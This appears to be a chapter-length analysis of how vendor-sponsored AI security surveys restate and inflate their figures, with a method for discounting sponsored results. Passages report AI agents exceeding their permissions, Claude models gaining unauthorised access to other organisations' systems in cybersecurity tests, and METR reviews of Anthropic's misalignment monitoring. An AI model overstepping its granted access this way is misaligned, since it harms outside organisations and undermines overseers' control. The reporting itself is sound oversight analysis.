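The press release for the Zenity survey reports a result and then restates it more strongly. CSA reported that agents had exceeded their permissions at 53% of organisations, and that only 8% of respondents said this never happens. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, then described such violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations".

He presumably subtracted the 8% from 100% and rounded 92% down. But 39% of respondents were in neither published group, and the release doesn't include their answers. Many of them may not have known the answer, since 44% of respondents had little or no confidence in their ability to detect threats specific to agents. If all 39% answered "don't know", 87% (53 out of 61) of those who gave a definite answer had seen at least one violation. Nine in ten is therefore a defensible guess at the share of organisations where an agent has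 ever overstepped.

The word "routine" is harder to defend because the published figures don't show how often violations happen at any organisation. A company would count among the 53% even if a single agent had opened the wrong folder once.

Like Kliger, CSA overstated the finding. In the same release, it introduced the 8% figure by saying that violations "are now routine", and on its page for the full report it describes agents as often exceeding their permissions "as part of routine operations". CSA's sole control of the analysis did not prevent the overstatement. However, CSA used the more modest "more than half" in the headline, and anyone who reads the whole release can see the overstatement.

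Careless restatement can also make a figure smaller. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* gives the 65% from the survey for Cequence, then uses "of those" to introduce the 29% with measurable impact and the 36% with a near miss. Taken literally, this means that only 19% of all enterprises (29% of the 65%) had a harmful incident. But the 29% and 36% add up to 65%, so they must be shares of the whole sample.

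### Gravitee's rogue agents

Gravitee hired the research firm Opinion Matters for a December 2025 survey of 750 senior technology staff at American and British firms with at least 250 employees. Gravitee announced that 88% of firms had "experienced or suspected" a security or data privacy incident related to AI agents in the previous 12 months.

The release doesn't show how many firms only suspected an incident, and a suspicion that proved unfounded would still count. The number could be large, because only 52% of firms reported an incident in Gravitee's later survey, and incidents are unlikely to have become that much rarer within months. NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) found that one in five organisations had at least one agent-related breach. Its title is almost the same as that of Gravitee's report, so a reader who remembered only the title could cite either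 figure.

In March 2026 Gravitee issued a second release, *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026), based on the same survey. Healthcare had the highest figure of any industry in the release, at more than 90%, compared with 88.7% for financial services and 87.3% for travel and transport. The figure for the whole sample was 88%, already almost nine in ten.

Chance could easily have put one industry above 90%. If each of the five industries named in the release had 150 respondents and a true rate of 88%, the standard error would be 2.7 points, and the highest result would average about 91%. The release therefore gives no reason to think healthcare has a special problem.

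The second release also drops the word "suspected". It says that healthcare organisations "experienced" an incident and that more than 80% of organisations in every major industry "admit to AI-related data leaks". But respondents had answered a question about security or privacy incidents that they had experienced or suspected, and someone who suspects an incident hasn't admitted to a leak. Readers can catch this by comparing the two releases, but a reader who saw only the second would have no reason to look for the first.

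Gravitee's most quotable claim was that 1.5 million AI agents are at risk of "going rogue". The figure is an extrapolation from a survey in which respondents' firms had an average of 36.9 agents. There are about 77,000 American and 8,250 British businesses of similar size to the respondents' firms, and multiplying their total by 36.9 gives 3.1 million agents. Respondents said that 47% of their agents were not actively monitored or secured, and 47% of 3.1 million is about 1.5 million.

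This calculation has the same weakness as national estimates of cybercrime losses. Each agent a respondent reports adds about 114 agents to the total, so one respondent who typed 10,000 would add 1.1 million. The sample may also contain too many heavy users of agents, which would directly inflate the total.

A lack of monitoring doesn't show that an agent is likely to misbehave. Gravitee defines going rogue as unintended or unwanted behaviour, such as making incorrect decisions. By that definition every agent is at risk, whether or not anyone monitors it. The survey may well have found a real gap in oversight, which "not actively monitored" would have described accurately.

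The press strengthened the claim further. Gravitee had written that agents without proper governance "can" go rogue. Quinn reported in *1.5 Million Enterprise AI Agents At Risk of 'Going Rogue'* that many of the agents were "already exhibiting" such behaviour. This had some basis, since Gravitee had mentioned cases of agents exposing data or deleting databases, but the survey did not measure how many agents had misbehaved.

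In July, Gravitee's *More AI agents now work in the US economy* (2026), a release that also launched a new product for managing agents, put the total at over 7 million, more than double the 3 million "recorded in January". The January figure was itself an extrapolation. Agents are surely multiplying, and two rough estimates can support that view, but the growth rate calculated from them could be far off.

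### Restless legs and the press

News coverage of restless legs syndrome is a well-documented example of how journalists handle prevalence figures when a company is promoting a condition. The syndrome is an urge to move the legs that comes on at rest, gets worse at night and eases with movement. In 2003 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline began a campaign to raise awareness of it, starting with press releases about trials of its drug ropinirole. Two months later the company issued a release about a survey it had funded but not yet published. According to the release's title, the survey revealed a "common yet under recognized disorder". American regulators approved ropinirole for the syndrome in 2005.

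Woloshin and Schwartz (2006), in *Giving Legs to Restless Legs*, searched major newspapers for the two years from November 2003 and found 33 articles that focused on restless legs syndrome. Almost two thirds of them gave a prevalence figure, typically one in ten adults or at least 12 million Americans. None of the 33 questioned the figure. One article questioned the definition of the disease, but presented such questioning as insensitive.

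The journalists had good reason to ask, because the common 10% figure came from a study that identified the syndrome with a single question instead of the four standard criteria, so people with leg cramps could count as cases. In a later large study, 7% of respondents met all four criteria, and only 2.7% had moderately or severely distressing symptoms at least twice a week. Woloshin and Schwartz thought even 2.7% was probably too high, because people with leg trouble are more likely to join a study about legs.

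The company's survey may not have caused the bad coverage. The 10% figure came from an earlier published study, not the unpublished survey, and journalists might have repeated it without any campaign. But the case shows that a company can get uncritical coverage without controlling the press. A fifth of the articles referred readers to the Restless Legs Foundation, and none of them mentioned that GlaxoSmithKline heavily subsidised it. Articles that credit an AI survey to CSA without naming the sponsor leave out the same kind of information.

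Woloshin and Schwartz advise journalists to ask how a study defined the disease and whether its sample represents the general population, and both questions apply to AI surveys. They also advise journalists to be suspicious of any common and troublesome disease that nobody had noticed before. That advice is less useful for AI agents, because few companies had them two years ago and a sudden rise in incidents is plausible. AI figures also appear outside newspapers. OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, relies on one report's finding that 32% of organisations had had a particular kind of breach.

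### The ransomware figure that MIT Sloan withdrew

In April 2025 the MIT Sloan School of Management published a working paper on ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of its four authors were from MIT and two from Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. The paper was a count of attacks, not a survey, but its main figure was restated in a similar way.

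In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) examined 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024 and attributed 2,272 of them (80.83%) to "threat actors utilizing AI". In the executive summary, they changed this to a claim that AI "drives 80%" of ransomware attacks, and in the subtitle they called 80% of attacks "AI-Driven".

The researchers classified criminal groups, rather than individual attacks, as using AI. If a group had used AI to polish one phishing email, all of its attacks could count. The paper lists eight prominent groups whose attacks add up to exactly 2,272, so the whole figure depends on eight judgements about who uses AI. LockBit accounts for 815 of the attacks, and if the researchers had classified it differently, the figure would have been 52%.

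Journalists repeated the strongest version of the claim. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) wrote that 80.83% of the attacks were "powered by artificial intelligence" and that the figure came from comprehensive real-world data.

TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reported that Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of these groups, then called the paper "almost complete nonsense". He objected that the paper gave no evidence for its claim that almost every major group uses AI, and that it described Emotet as AI-driven, although he said this malware had not existed for years. He also argued that people who respond to attacks for a living mostly see familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and devices nobody has updated.

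MIT Sloan took the paper down and promised a revised version. It also edited its own article about the research, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, which now begins with an editor's note about the removal of references to the paper. Michael Siegel, one of the authors, replied that the main points were that criminals increasingly use AI in ransomware, that someone should find a way to measure this, and that companies can prepare. Those points are reasonable but much weaker than the paper's subtitle.

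Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* adds that Safe Security funded the collaboration and that two MIT professors sat on the company's board. That doesn't prove the funding caused the error, and academics with no sponsor also overstate their results. Critics could challenge the figure because the paper was public, named the groups and gave the number of attacks for each. Few sponsored surveys contain anything outsiders could check this way.

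The correction did not reach everyone who had seen the claim. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* points out that the same TechRadar writer covered both the original figure and the study's withdrawal. The second article didn't mention the first, and TechRadar had not added a link or a correction to the original.

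## What surveys say about safeguards and deployment practices

Most AI risk surveys also ask organisations how well they protect themselves. Respondents and sponsors usually want opposite answers, because managers like to report good controls and a company that sells controls would like to hear that they are missing. A sponsor can still get the result it wants by asking respondents how confident they are, asking a second question that casts doubt on the answer, and publishing the gap between the two.

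### Why organisations overstate their safeguards

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good. A security manager asked whether the company monitors its agents is also evaluating their own work. EY's survey of executives was anonymous, which helps but doesn't remove the bias, because people like to think well of themselves even in private.

Managers answering a survey may worry that a written admission of a missing control could reach a regulator or an opponent in court. Some will claim to have the control, and others will skip the question. Skipping also raises the reported share of respondents with the control if analysts calculate percentages only among those who answered. In public documents, legal caution can instead discourage false claims, because a company could be sued for advertising a safeguard it doesn't have.

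Senior respondents often know their company's policies but not whether employees follow them. A chief risk officer may have approved a rule against pasting customer data into public chatbots without knowing how many employees ignore it. All of EY's respondents were top executives, and EY reports that half lacked a high level of visibility into how employees use AI agents. (It is unclear from the release whether that means half of all the companies or half of those that let employees build agents.) Junior staff can also answer wrongly, since an engineer may never have heard of a policy that the legal department wrote.

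Medical researchers have measured this kind of overstatement by comparing doctors' accounts with objective records. In 1999 Alyce Adams and three colleagues reviewed studies of whether doctors follow clinical guidelines. Doctors reported higher adherence than the objective measure showed in 87% of 37 comparisons, and the median overstatement was 27 percentage points. A manager answering for a whole company has less personal reason to exaggerate than a doctor describing their own work, but also knows less, so the gap could be smaller or larger. Nobody seems to have published a similar set of comparisons for companies' AI controls.

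### Having a policy, applying it and having it work

Suppose a law firm bans its staff from putting client documents into public chatbots. The firm has a policy as soon as the partners approve the text. It applies the policy if it trains staff, blocks the chatbots on office computers and follows up on violations. The policy works if fewer documents leak than would have leaked without it. A firm can approve a ban and never enforce it, or enforce it strictly and still have leaks because staff switch to their own phones.

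Survey questions cover all of these, but a reader can easily mistake one for another.

| What respondents reported | Survey | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible-AI policies | Stanford HAI and McKinsey | 89% | Having a policy |
| Clear guardrails for agents | Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | 66% | Having a policy |
| Formal process for retiring agents | Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | 21% | Having a policy |
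| Active mitigation of inaccuracy | Stanford HAI and McKinsey | 71% | Applying it |
| Automatic blocking of agents that exceed their scope | Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | 11% | Applying it |
| Fewer AI incidents because of the policies | Stanford HAI and McKinsey | 25% | Whether it works |

In the Token Security survey, 66% of respondents had clear guardrails and 11% automatically blocked an agent that crossed them, so at least 55% had guardrails without automatic blocking. That isn't necessarily negligent, since 38% required a human to approve the action, which may be the better choice when the agent is doing something useful. Another 24% required a log entry, which helps only if someone reads it. The release leaves out the remaining 27% of answers, some of which may describe other ways of stopping an agent.

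The 25% who credited their policies with reducing incidents are hard to reconcile with the incident rate in the same survey. Only 8% of organisations reported any AI incident that year, the same share as the year before, and an organisation that had no incidents can't have reduced their number. Respondents may have been thinking of earlier years, or they may have defined "incident" more broadly when crediting their policies than when reporting incidents. The 25% therefore reflects respondents' impressions and does not measure whether the policies work.

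Respondents sometimes admit to gaps. From a list of 15 risks, 44% considered unintended actions by AI systems a relevant risk, but only 29% said they were actively mitigating it. A long list may make such admissions easier, because respondents can report progress on some risks while leaving others blank. But respondents decided for themselves what "actively mitigating" meant, and some may have counted a warning under a chatbot's answers.

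### When confident respondents report failures

The best available check on a survey claim about safeguards is often a second question to the same respondents. The sample and sponsor stay the same, and an admission that safeguards failed is usually more believable than a claim that they are strong. Three recent surveys include such a check, and their sponsors drew attention to it.

Executives surveyed by EY reported that their companies had introduced seven out of ten responsible-AI measures on average. When EY asked them to identify appropriate controls for five AI risks, only 12% answered correctly on average. The figure for chief risk officers was 11%, but chance could easily produce a one-point difference.

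The release does not include the test, and the 12% could mean two things. The words "on average" suggest that it is the average share of correct answers across the five risks, in which case the executives did about as well as people guessing among eight options. If it is the share of executives who got all five right, their average score could have been much higher, because someone with a 65% chance of being right on each risk would get all five right about 12% of the time if the answers were independent. EY also decided which controls counted as appropriate, and other specialists might disagree.

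The score makes the executives less reliable sources on the seven measures, because someone who doesn't know what a control is for can hardly judge whether it works. Even a terrible score would not prove that the measures are missing, since a finance director can know that the company has an AI oversight committee without knowing which control reduces biased outputs. EY sells consulting on this subject and had launched a set of AI risk management products four months before the release.

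EY also found that respondents with real-time monitoring were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth and 65% more likely to report improved cost savings. The same executives supplied both answers, so an optimistic executive could report good monitoring and good results even if neither caused the other. The release also contains small, careless inconsistencies. It dates the survey to August and September in one place and July and August in another, and gives the number of executive roles as both 11 and 10.

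The contrast is starker in the Token Security survey, where 68% of respondents reported strong visibility of their agents, but 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, half of them more than once. The two shares add up to 150%, so at least 50% of respondents must have given both answers.

A company could honestly report both strong visibility and the discovery of unknown agents, because good detection tools find such agents just as they find incidents. The questions also cover different times, so a company that found ten unknown agents in March could have strong visibility by December. Still, the answers show that many companies that rated their visibility highly had recently had gaps in it.

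The Cloud Security Alliance went further in its headline, which said that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents. It also wrote that the number of "undiscovered" agents contradicted respondents' confidence. But the respondents had discovered these agents, and they couldn't have reported any they hadn't discovered. The stronger wording suits Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, because it implies that companies still have agents they don't know about.

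Careless respondents can create part of such a gap, because people who say yes to everything will claim both strong visibility and unknown agents. In Pew's opt-in sample, 18% of respondents said yes to at least one impossible claim. If the same share of the Token sample had said yes to everything, the minimum overlap would fall from 50% of the whole sample to 39% of the remaining respondents, which would weaken the contrast but not eliminate it.

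AvePoint's survey compares confidence with incidents more directly. *Most firms hit by AI security incidents, study finds* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 82.7% of AvePoint's 750 respondents were very or extremely confident that they could prevent unauthorised AI data access. Yet 72% of the very confident and 62% of the extremely confident had experienced such an incident in the previous 12 months.

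Confidence did not guarantee safety, and whether it was a useful sign of safety depends on the remaining 17.3% of respondents, for whom Mitchell gives no figure. Confidence would be a fairly good guide to which companies are better protected if 90% of them had experienced unauthorised access, but worse than useless if only 50% had. The two published figures support the more favourable reading, because the most confident group had fewer incidents. If the two groups were about the same size, the ten-point difference would be 2.7 standard errors, more than chance would normally produce.

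Some confident respondents may also have fixed the problem after their incident. Others may notice more incidents because they have the best monitoring, in which case the true difference between confident and worried companies would be larger than it looks.

AvePoint's chief technology officer, John Peluso, concluded that confidence alone can't measure trust in AI, and that companies need visibility, enforceable governance and the ability to audit. AvePoint sells data governance software, and a finding that confident companies also fail gives it a sales argument for managers who think their controls are fine. Those managers would otherwise be the hardest to sell to, because a finding that many companies have weak controls mainly worries managers who already suspect that theirs are weak.

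### From 24% to 11%

The AI Index reports one of the more encouraging figures on safeguards, a fall in the share of organisations without responsible-AI policies from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. Stanford HAI lists this among the highlights of its chapter on responsible AI. However, the figure comes from a question about the effects of respondents' policies, with "have not implemented" as one of the options, rather than from a separate question about whether they had a policy.

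With about 750 respondents in the first year and 500 in the second, a fall of 13 points is about six standard errors, so sampling error can't explain it, but a change in who answered might. According to McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, the first survey reached more than 750 leaders in 38 countries, in roles that included law, engineering and finance. McKinsey describes the second group more narrowly, as people who handle or specialise in AI governance, risk or investment. The two groups may overlap a great deal. But if the second survey reached more specialists, it probably also reached more companies with written policies, because companies that employ someone to manage AI risk usually have them.

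Suppose 5% of companies with AI risk specialists have no policy, compared with 45% of other companies. If companies with specialists made up 53% of the first sample and 85% of the second, the share without a policy would fall from 24% to 11% even if no company had written a new policy. Such a large shift in the sample seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the fall.

The list of answers changed as well. In 2025 respondents could choose "increased user adoption", which has no figure for 2024. The percentages exclude anyone who chose no answer, so a new option could bring in people with policies who would otherwise have left the question blank. This effect is probably small, since adding ten such people to every 100 respondents would lower 24% only to 22%.

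Comparing similar organisations across years helps separate a real change from a change in the sample. Stanford HAI does this by region for its maturity score, which rates responsible-AI practices on a four-level scale. The average rose from 2.0 to 2.3 and increased in all four regions, by 0.1 points in North America and 0.4 in Latin America, so a different mix of regions can't fully explain the increase. However, McKinsey added a fifth component covering controls on AI agents in the second year, so the two averages may not measure quite the same thing.

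The regional scores are also puzzling. McKinsey's first write-up gave the United States a score of 2.4, while Stanford HAI gives North America 2.1 for the same year. If four fifths of the North American respondents were American, the others would have had to average 0.9, so it seems more likely that someone recalculated the scores between the two publications.

Respondents' standards can change too. Among organisations that had an AI incident, the share rating their response as good or excellent fell from 67% in the first year to 42% in the second. Only about 60 organisations had incidents in the first year and 40 in the second, but the 25-point fall is still about 2.5 standard errors. These companies may have handled incidents worse, or they may have learned what a good response looks like and judged themselves more harshly. Similarly, in AvePoint's survey, the share of organisations that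 could not tell whether employees were using unauthorised generative AI tools rose from 6.3% to 17.6% in a year. Companies may have become less able to track the tools their employees used, or more managers may have noticed how little they could see.

Some of the fall from 24% to 11% is probably real. New AI laws have given companies reasons to write policies, and the share reporting that no regulation influenced their practices fell from 17% to 12% in the same survey. But readers can't tell from the published figures how much is real. To find out, McKinsey could ask the same organisations the question each year, or weight both samples to the same mix of industries, company sizes and respondents' jobs.

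### What AI developers report about themselves

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish much longer accounts of their safeguards than a survey can collect. The OECD launched a voluntary framework in February 2025 through which organisations describe how their practices compare with the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, an international code for developers of advanced AI. The OECD's preliminary analysis covers 20 organisations, which chose to take part and wrote their own submissions. Readers can therefore infer little about other developers from how many of the 20 have a particular safeguard. Unlike a private survey, though, the framework is public, so outsiders can see which large developers have not submitted anything.

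Developers can also choose which test results to publish. In a comparison of leading models, Stanford HAI found that almost all developers reported results on standard capability tests, but most entries for safety and fairness tests were blank. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of these tests. Stanford HAI cautions that developers do test safety internally and that fairness is hard to score in a way that suits every use. Even so, without published results, outsiders cannot compare models on safety as they can on mathematics or coding.

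Honest self-reports can also be incomplete. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts, which included a fourth incident, in August while assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

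Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It did all the checking itself, partly by using Claude to review 9.2 million flagged transcripts, but the prospect of an outside reader led the company to discover what it had missed. If a company with complete records and a strong reason to look can miss one incident in four, a manager who spends ten seconds on a survey question can easily miss more.

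METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, which argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks its case on misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) into eight claims. It also lists limitations and describes how the company monitors internal use of its models. Critics can dispute each claim, whereas a survey respondent who ticks "clear guardrails" gives them nothing specific to dispute.

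In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read an internal version of the report that contained more than the public one. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but that it was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

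The same distinction applies to ordinary companies. A company may have had no AI incidents because its safeguards work, or because its AI systems can't yet do much damage. In the second case, its record is little evidence that it will avoid incidents once it gives those systems more to do.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. They were therefore checking a fuller version of the company's own account, not conducting an audit in the usual sense. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the team did not change its conclusions after the company's comments.

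METR had much more access in November, when it examined whether Anthropic's models might dangerously speed up AI research. Anthropic shared the private report and extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

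Part of the disagreement concerned wording. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. Publicly, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with that estimate, but it left out the uncertainty, and a reader could take "not yet" to mean that a factor of 2 was still some way off.

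In an earlier and more critical review in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low", and expected Anthropic to revise the public text. METR was less satisfied than Anthropic in all three reviews. The reviews involve only one developer and one reviewer, so they can't show how much developers in general overstate their safeguards. But a company that lets outsiders read its private reports probably has less to hide, so the gap may well be larger at companies that don't.

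Outside review also has limits. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, but readers still have to trust its judgement. METR also depends on developers for access, much as the Cloud Security Alliance depends on sponsors for its next survey.

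Even full access would not settle every question. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. An auditor could check a manager's answer about how many agents a company runs by counting the agents on its network, but has no equivalent way to check a developer's claim that its models would not try to evade monitoring.

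## How far to discount a sponsored figure

Token Security, which sells protection against incidents involving AI agents, paid for the survey in which 65% of respondents reported such an incident. People disagree about whether this sponsorship should lower confidence in the figure. Judging a claim by its origin instead of its merits is what logicians call the genetic fallacy, and the figure could be right no matter who paid for it.

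### Whether the funder should count

The objection is sound when readers can check a claim for themselves. If Token Security published a mathematical proof, readers could check every step, and the company's interests would not affect whether the proof was valid.

A survey figure is like testimony. Readers of the press release can't check the 418 answers, so they have to trust that the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) found suitable respondents, asked them a fair question and reported the answers accurately. The fact that a vendor paid for the survey doesn't show that the 65% is wrong, but it is a good reason to want more evidence and to give the figure less weight than if it came from someone with nothing to sell.

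A stronger version of the objection is that, even if this is true, funding becomes irrelevant once the methods are fully known. A sponsor can influence a figure only through the questions, the sample, the analysis and the decision to publish. Someone who knew all of these would learn nothing more from the sponsor's name, just as a mechanic who has taken a used car apart doesn't need to know how badly the owner wants to sell it.

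American courts come close to this position. Parties to lawsuits often commission surveys as evidence to support their side. In *Reference Guide on Survey Research*, a chapter of a manual for judges, Diamond, Kugler and Druckman (2025) advise courts to assess a survey's questions, population and choice of sample on their quality, "irrespective of who suggested them". They cite a 1996 case between two drug companies in which one objected that the other's lawyers had reviewed the survey's design. The court gave the objection little weight because the objecting company had not identified any flaw that the lawyers might have caused.

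However, Diamond and colleagues limit this advice to what a court can see. They warn that a court may not be able to see how a survey was carried out, and recommend keeping lawyers away from the interviews, tabulation and interpretation. CSA's arrangement with Token Security meets part of that standard, since CSA's own analysts interpreted the data.

Readers of AI surveys see much less than a court does. The Token release doesn't include the questionnaire or explain how CSA recruited respondents. Even a complete account of one survey's methods wouldn't show whether the sponsor had withheld another survey. The Cochrane review found that company-funded drug trials favour their sponsors even when they pass the standard checks, so readers may be wrong to think they know a survey's methods fully.

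Readers should discount a figure more heavily for its sponsor when more of the survey's methods are undisclosed. They shouldn't discount it twice for the same flaw. Someone who has read the questionnaire and marked the figure down because it defines "incident" loosely shouldn't mark it down again because the sponsor wanted that definition.

The same test applies to people who don't sell anything. Like security vendors, groups that campaign for stricter AI laws gain from high incident figures, while opponents of such laws gain from low ones. Academics gain from striking results, and some also take company money, as the MIT ransomware researchers did. A ministry that promotes AI would prefer few reported incidents, while a cybersecurity agency asking for a bigger budget might prefer many.

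These groups tend to differ in how much they reveal. National statistical offices usually publish their questionnaires, so outsiders could tell that a new question produced most of the Census Bureau's jump in AI use. An advocacy group that issues only a press release deserves the same discount as a vendor that does so. An interested sponsor is not always to blame for a wrong figure. The Bible Society had an obvious interest in rising church attendance, but the error in its survey came from fraudulent respondents whom YouGov had failed to catch.

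A disinterested survey may not measure what the reader needs to know. Diamond and colleagues note that surveys not designed for a lawsuit may carry less risk of bias, but may also ask irrelevant questions or cover the wrong population. The Census survey, for example, is disinterested but doesn't measure agent incidents.

### How doctors discount company-funded trials

Readers can be right to consider the funder and still do it badly. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, tested this on 269 American internal medicine specialists. The doctors read short summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The team randomly varied how rigorous each trial was, through features such as blinding, sample size and dropout rates, and who was said to have funded it. Some doctors read that the funder was a drug company,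 and others that it was the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government agency.

The doctors had more confidence in the more rigorous trials and were more willing to prescribe the drugs those trials tested. But according to a summary by NEJM, the journal that published the study, if a company had funded a trial, they were less likely to consider it rigorous, trust it or act on it. They trusted NIH-funded trials most. Aaron Kesselheim, who led the study, told Medical Xpress (2012) that doctors marked down company-funded research by similar amounts whether its quality was high or low.

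This worried the team, who argued that rigour, not the funding disclosure, should be a primary determinant of a trial's credibility (quoted in Petrie-Flom Center, 2012). The doctors were clearly wrong on at least one point. A company's name can't change whether a trial was blinded, so it shouldn't have changed how rigorous they thought the described methods were.

Trusting the results less is easier to defend, because a sponsor can choose a flattering comparison before even a rigorous trial begins. But a sponsor has fewer ways to influence the result of a large, blinded trial than of a small, open one. If the doctors discounted weak trials by the right amount, they probably discounted strong ones too much.

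Not everyone shared the team's concern. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), an NEJM blog post on the study, supports the doctors' scepticism. It also mentions a weakness in the experiment. The doctors knew that the trials were imaginary and that the researchers were studying funding disclosures. Some may have acted more sceptical than they would be at work.

Two other randomised experiments found little or no discounting. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* reports that a funding disclosure made no difference to how reliable or relevant Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of a fictitious drug, despite their views about the industry. Psychiatrists who received visits from drug company representatives, or money from a company, found the trial more credible. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence that such statements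 had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence.

Readers may discount a sponsored figure too much, or believe they are discounting it when they aren't. If they write the discount down as a number, other people can see the assumption and argue with it, though the number may still be wrong.

### What an alarming finding is worth

Suppose a reader thinks the risk from AI agents is equally likely to be high or low, and a vendor then publishes a survey with an alarming result. If the risk is high, the chance of such a result might be 90%. But the vendor helped choose the questions and could decide what to publish, so the chance might still be 70% if the risk is low.

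The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. To update a belief, the reader multiplies the odds by this ratio. Odds of 1 to 1 (a probability of 50%) become 1.29 to 1 (about 56%), an increase of only six percentage points.

| Chance of an alarming result if the risk is low | Likelihood ratio | A 50% belief in high risk becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 90% |
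| 30% | 3 | 75% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 70% | 1.29 | 56% |
| 90% | 1 | 50% |

The 90% and 70% are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own. The key number is the probability that the survey would have produced the same headline if agents were fairly safe. If a vendor would publish an alarming figure regardless of the truth, the two probabilities are equal, as in the last row, and the survey should be ignored. It would be evidence of low risk only if the ratio were below 1, and a vendor's interest in alarming people gives no reason to expect that.

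### Correcting a percentage

A likelihood ratio suits a yes-or-no question, such as whether the risk is high, but for a percentage it is more useful to estimate how far the bias has shifted the figure.

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. A share of 50% has log-odds of 0, 65% has 0.62 and 8% has −2.44. A simple model of a survey figure is:

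reported log-odds = true log-odds + bias + sampling error

On this scale, a correction cannot push a figure below 0% or above 100%. A bias of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which would turn a true 10% into 23% and a true 50% into 73%. The scale also suits non-response, because if affected firms are k times as likely to answer as other firms, the odds in the survey are exactly k times the true odds. If affected firms are three times as likely to answer, the bias is 1.1.

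The size of the bias is almost never known, so the reader has to subtract a best guess and widen the range to allow for the guess being wrong. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) sets out a practical way of doing this for medical studies.

Their example was an injection that stops pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood from forming antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one of their eight studies was a randomised trial. For each study, they described an ideal version, then listed how the real study fell short of it and how the ideal version differed from the question British policymakers were asking. Four assessors then considered each bias separately. For most biases, they asked what effect the study would have appeared to find if the injection did nothing, and marked a range they thought had a two-in-three chance of containing the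 answer.

Before the correction, the pooled odds ratio was 0.28 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.46), meaning that the injection cut the odds of forming antibodies by 72%. After it, the ratio was 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56). The injection looked slightly better, so allowing for bias doesn't always shrink the estimated effect. But the variance almost tripled, as if the studies had lost about 60% of their cases.

The four assessors' separate results ranged only from 0.25 to 0.31. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the assessors were the paper's four authors, who may have thought alike.

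### The 65% survey

The same method can be applied to the Token survey, but nobody has measured that survey's bias, so every input below is an assumption. The aim is to estimate the share of organisations that had a confirmed security incident involving an agent in the past year. The ranges are guesses of the kind Turner and colleagues asked for, each with a two-in-three chance of containing the true value.

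| Source of bias | Odds multiplied by | Mean bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected people more or less willing to answer | 0.8 to 2.5 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Loose readings of "incident", and careless answers | 1.2 to 4 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Incidents that respondents missed or concealed | 0.4 to 1.2 | −0.37 | 0.55 |
| Choices in analysis and release | 1 to 1.6 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Total | 1 to 7.5 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

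The mean of the total bias is the sum of the individual means. If the biases are independent, its standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. Both are close to 1, so the calculation can use 1 for each. With those values, there is about a one in six chance that the total bias is downward.

The sponsor would be responsible for only some of this bias. Respondents would miss or conceal incidents no matter who paid for the survey, and an academic could write an equally loose question.

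The reported log-odds are 0.62. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.38, or 41%. The sampling standard error is 0.10 on this scale, and combining it with the bias's standard deviation of 1 gives √(1² + 0.10²), or 1.005. The 95% range in log-odds is therefore −0.38 plus or minus 1.97, or about 9% to 83%.

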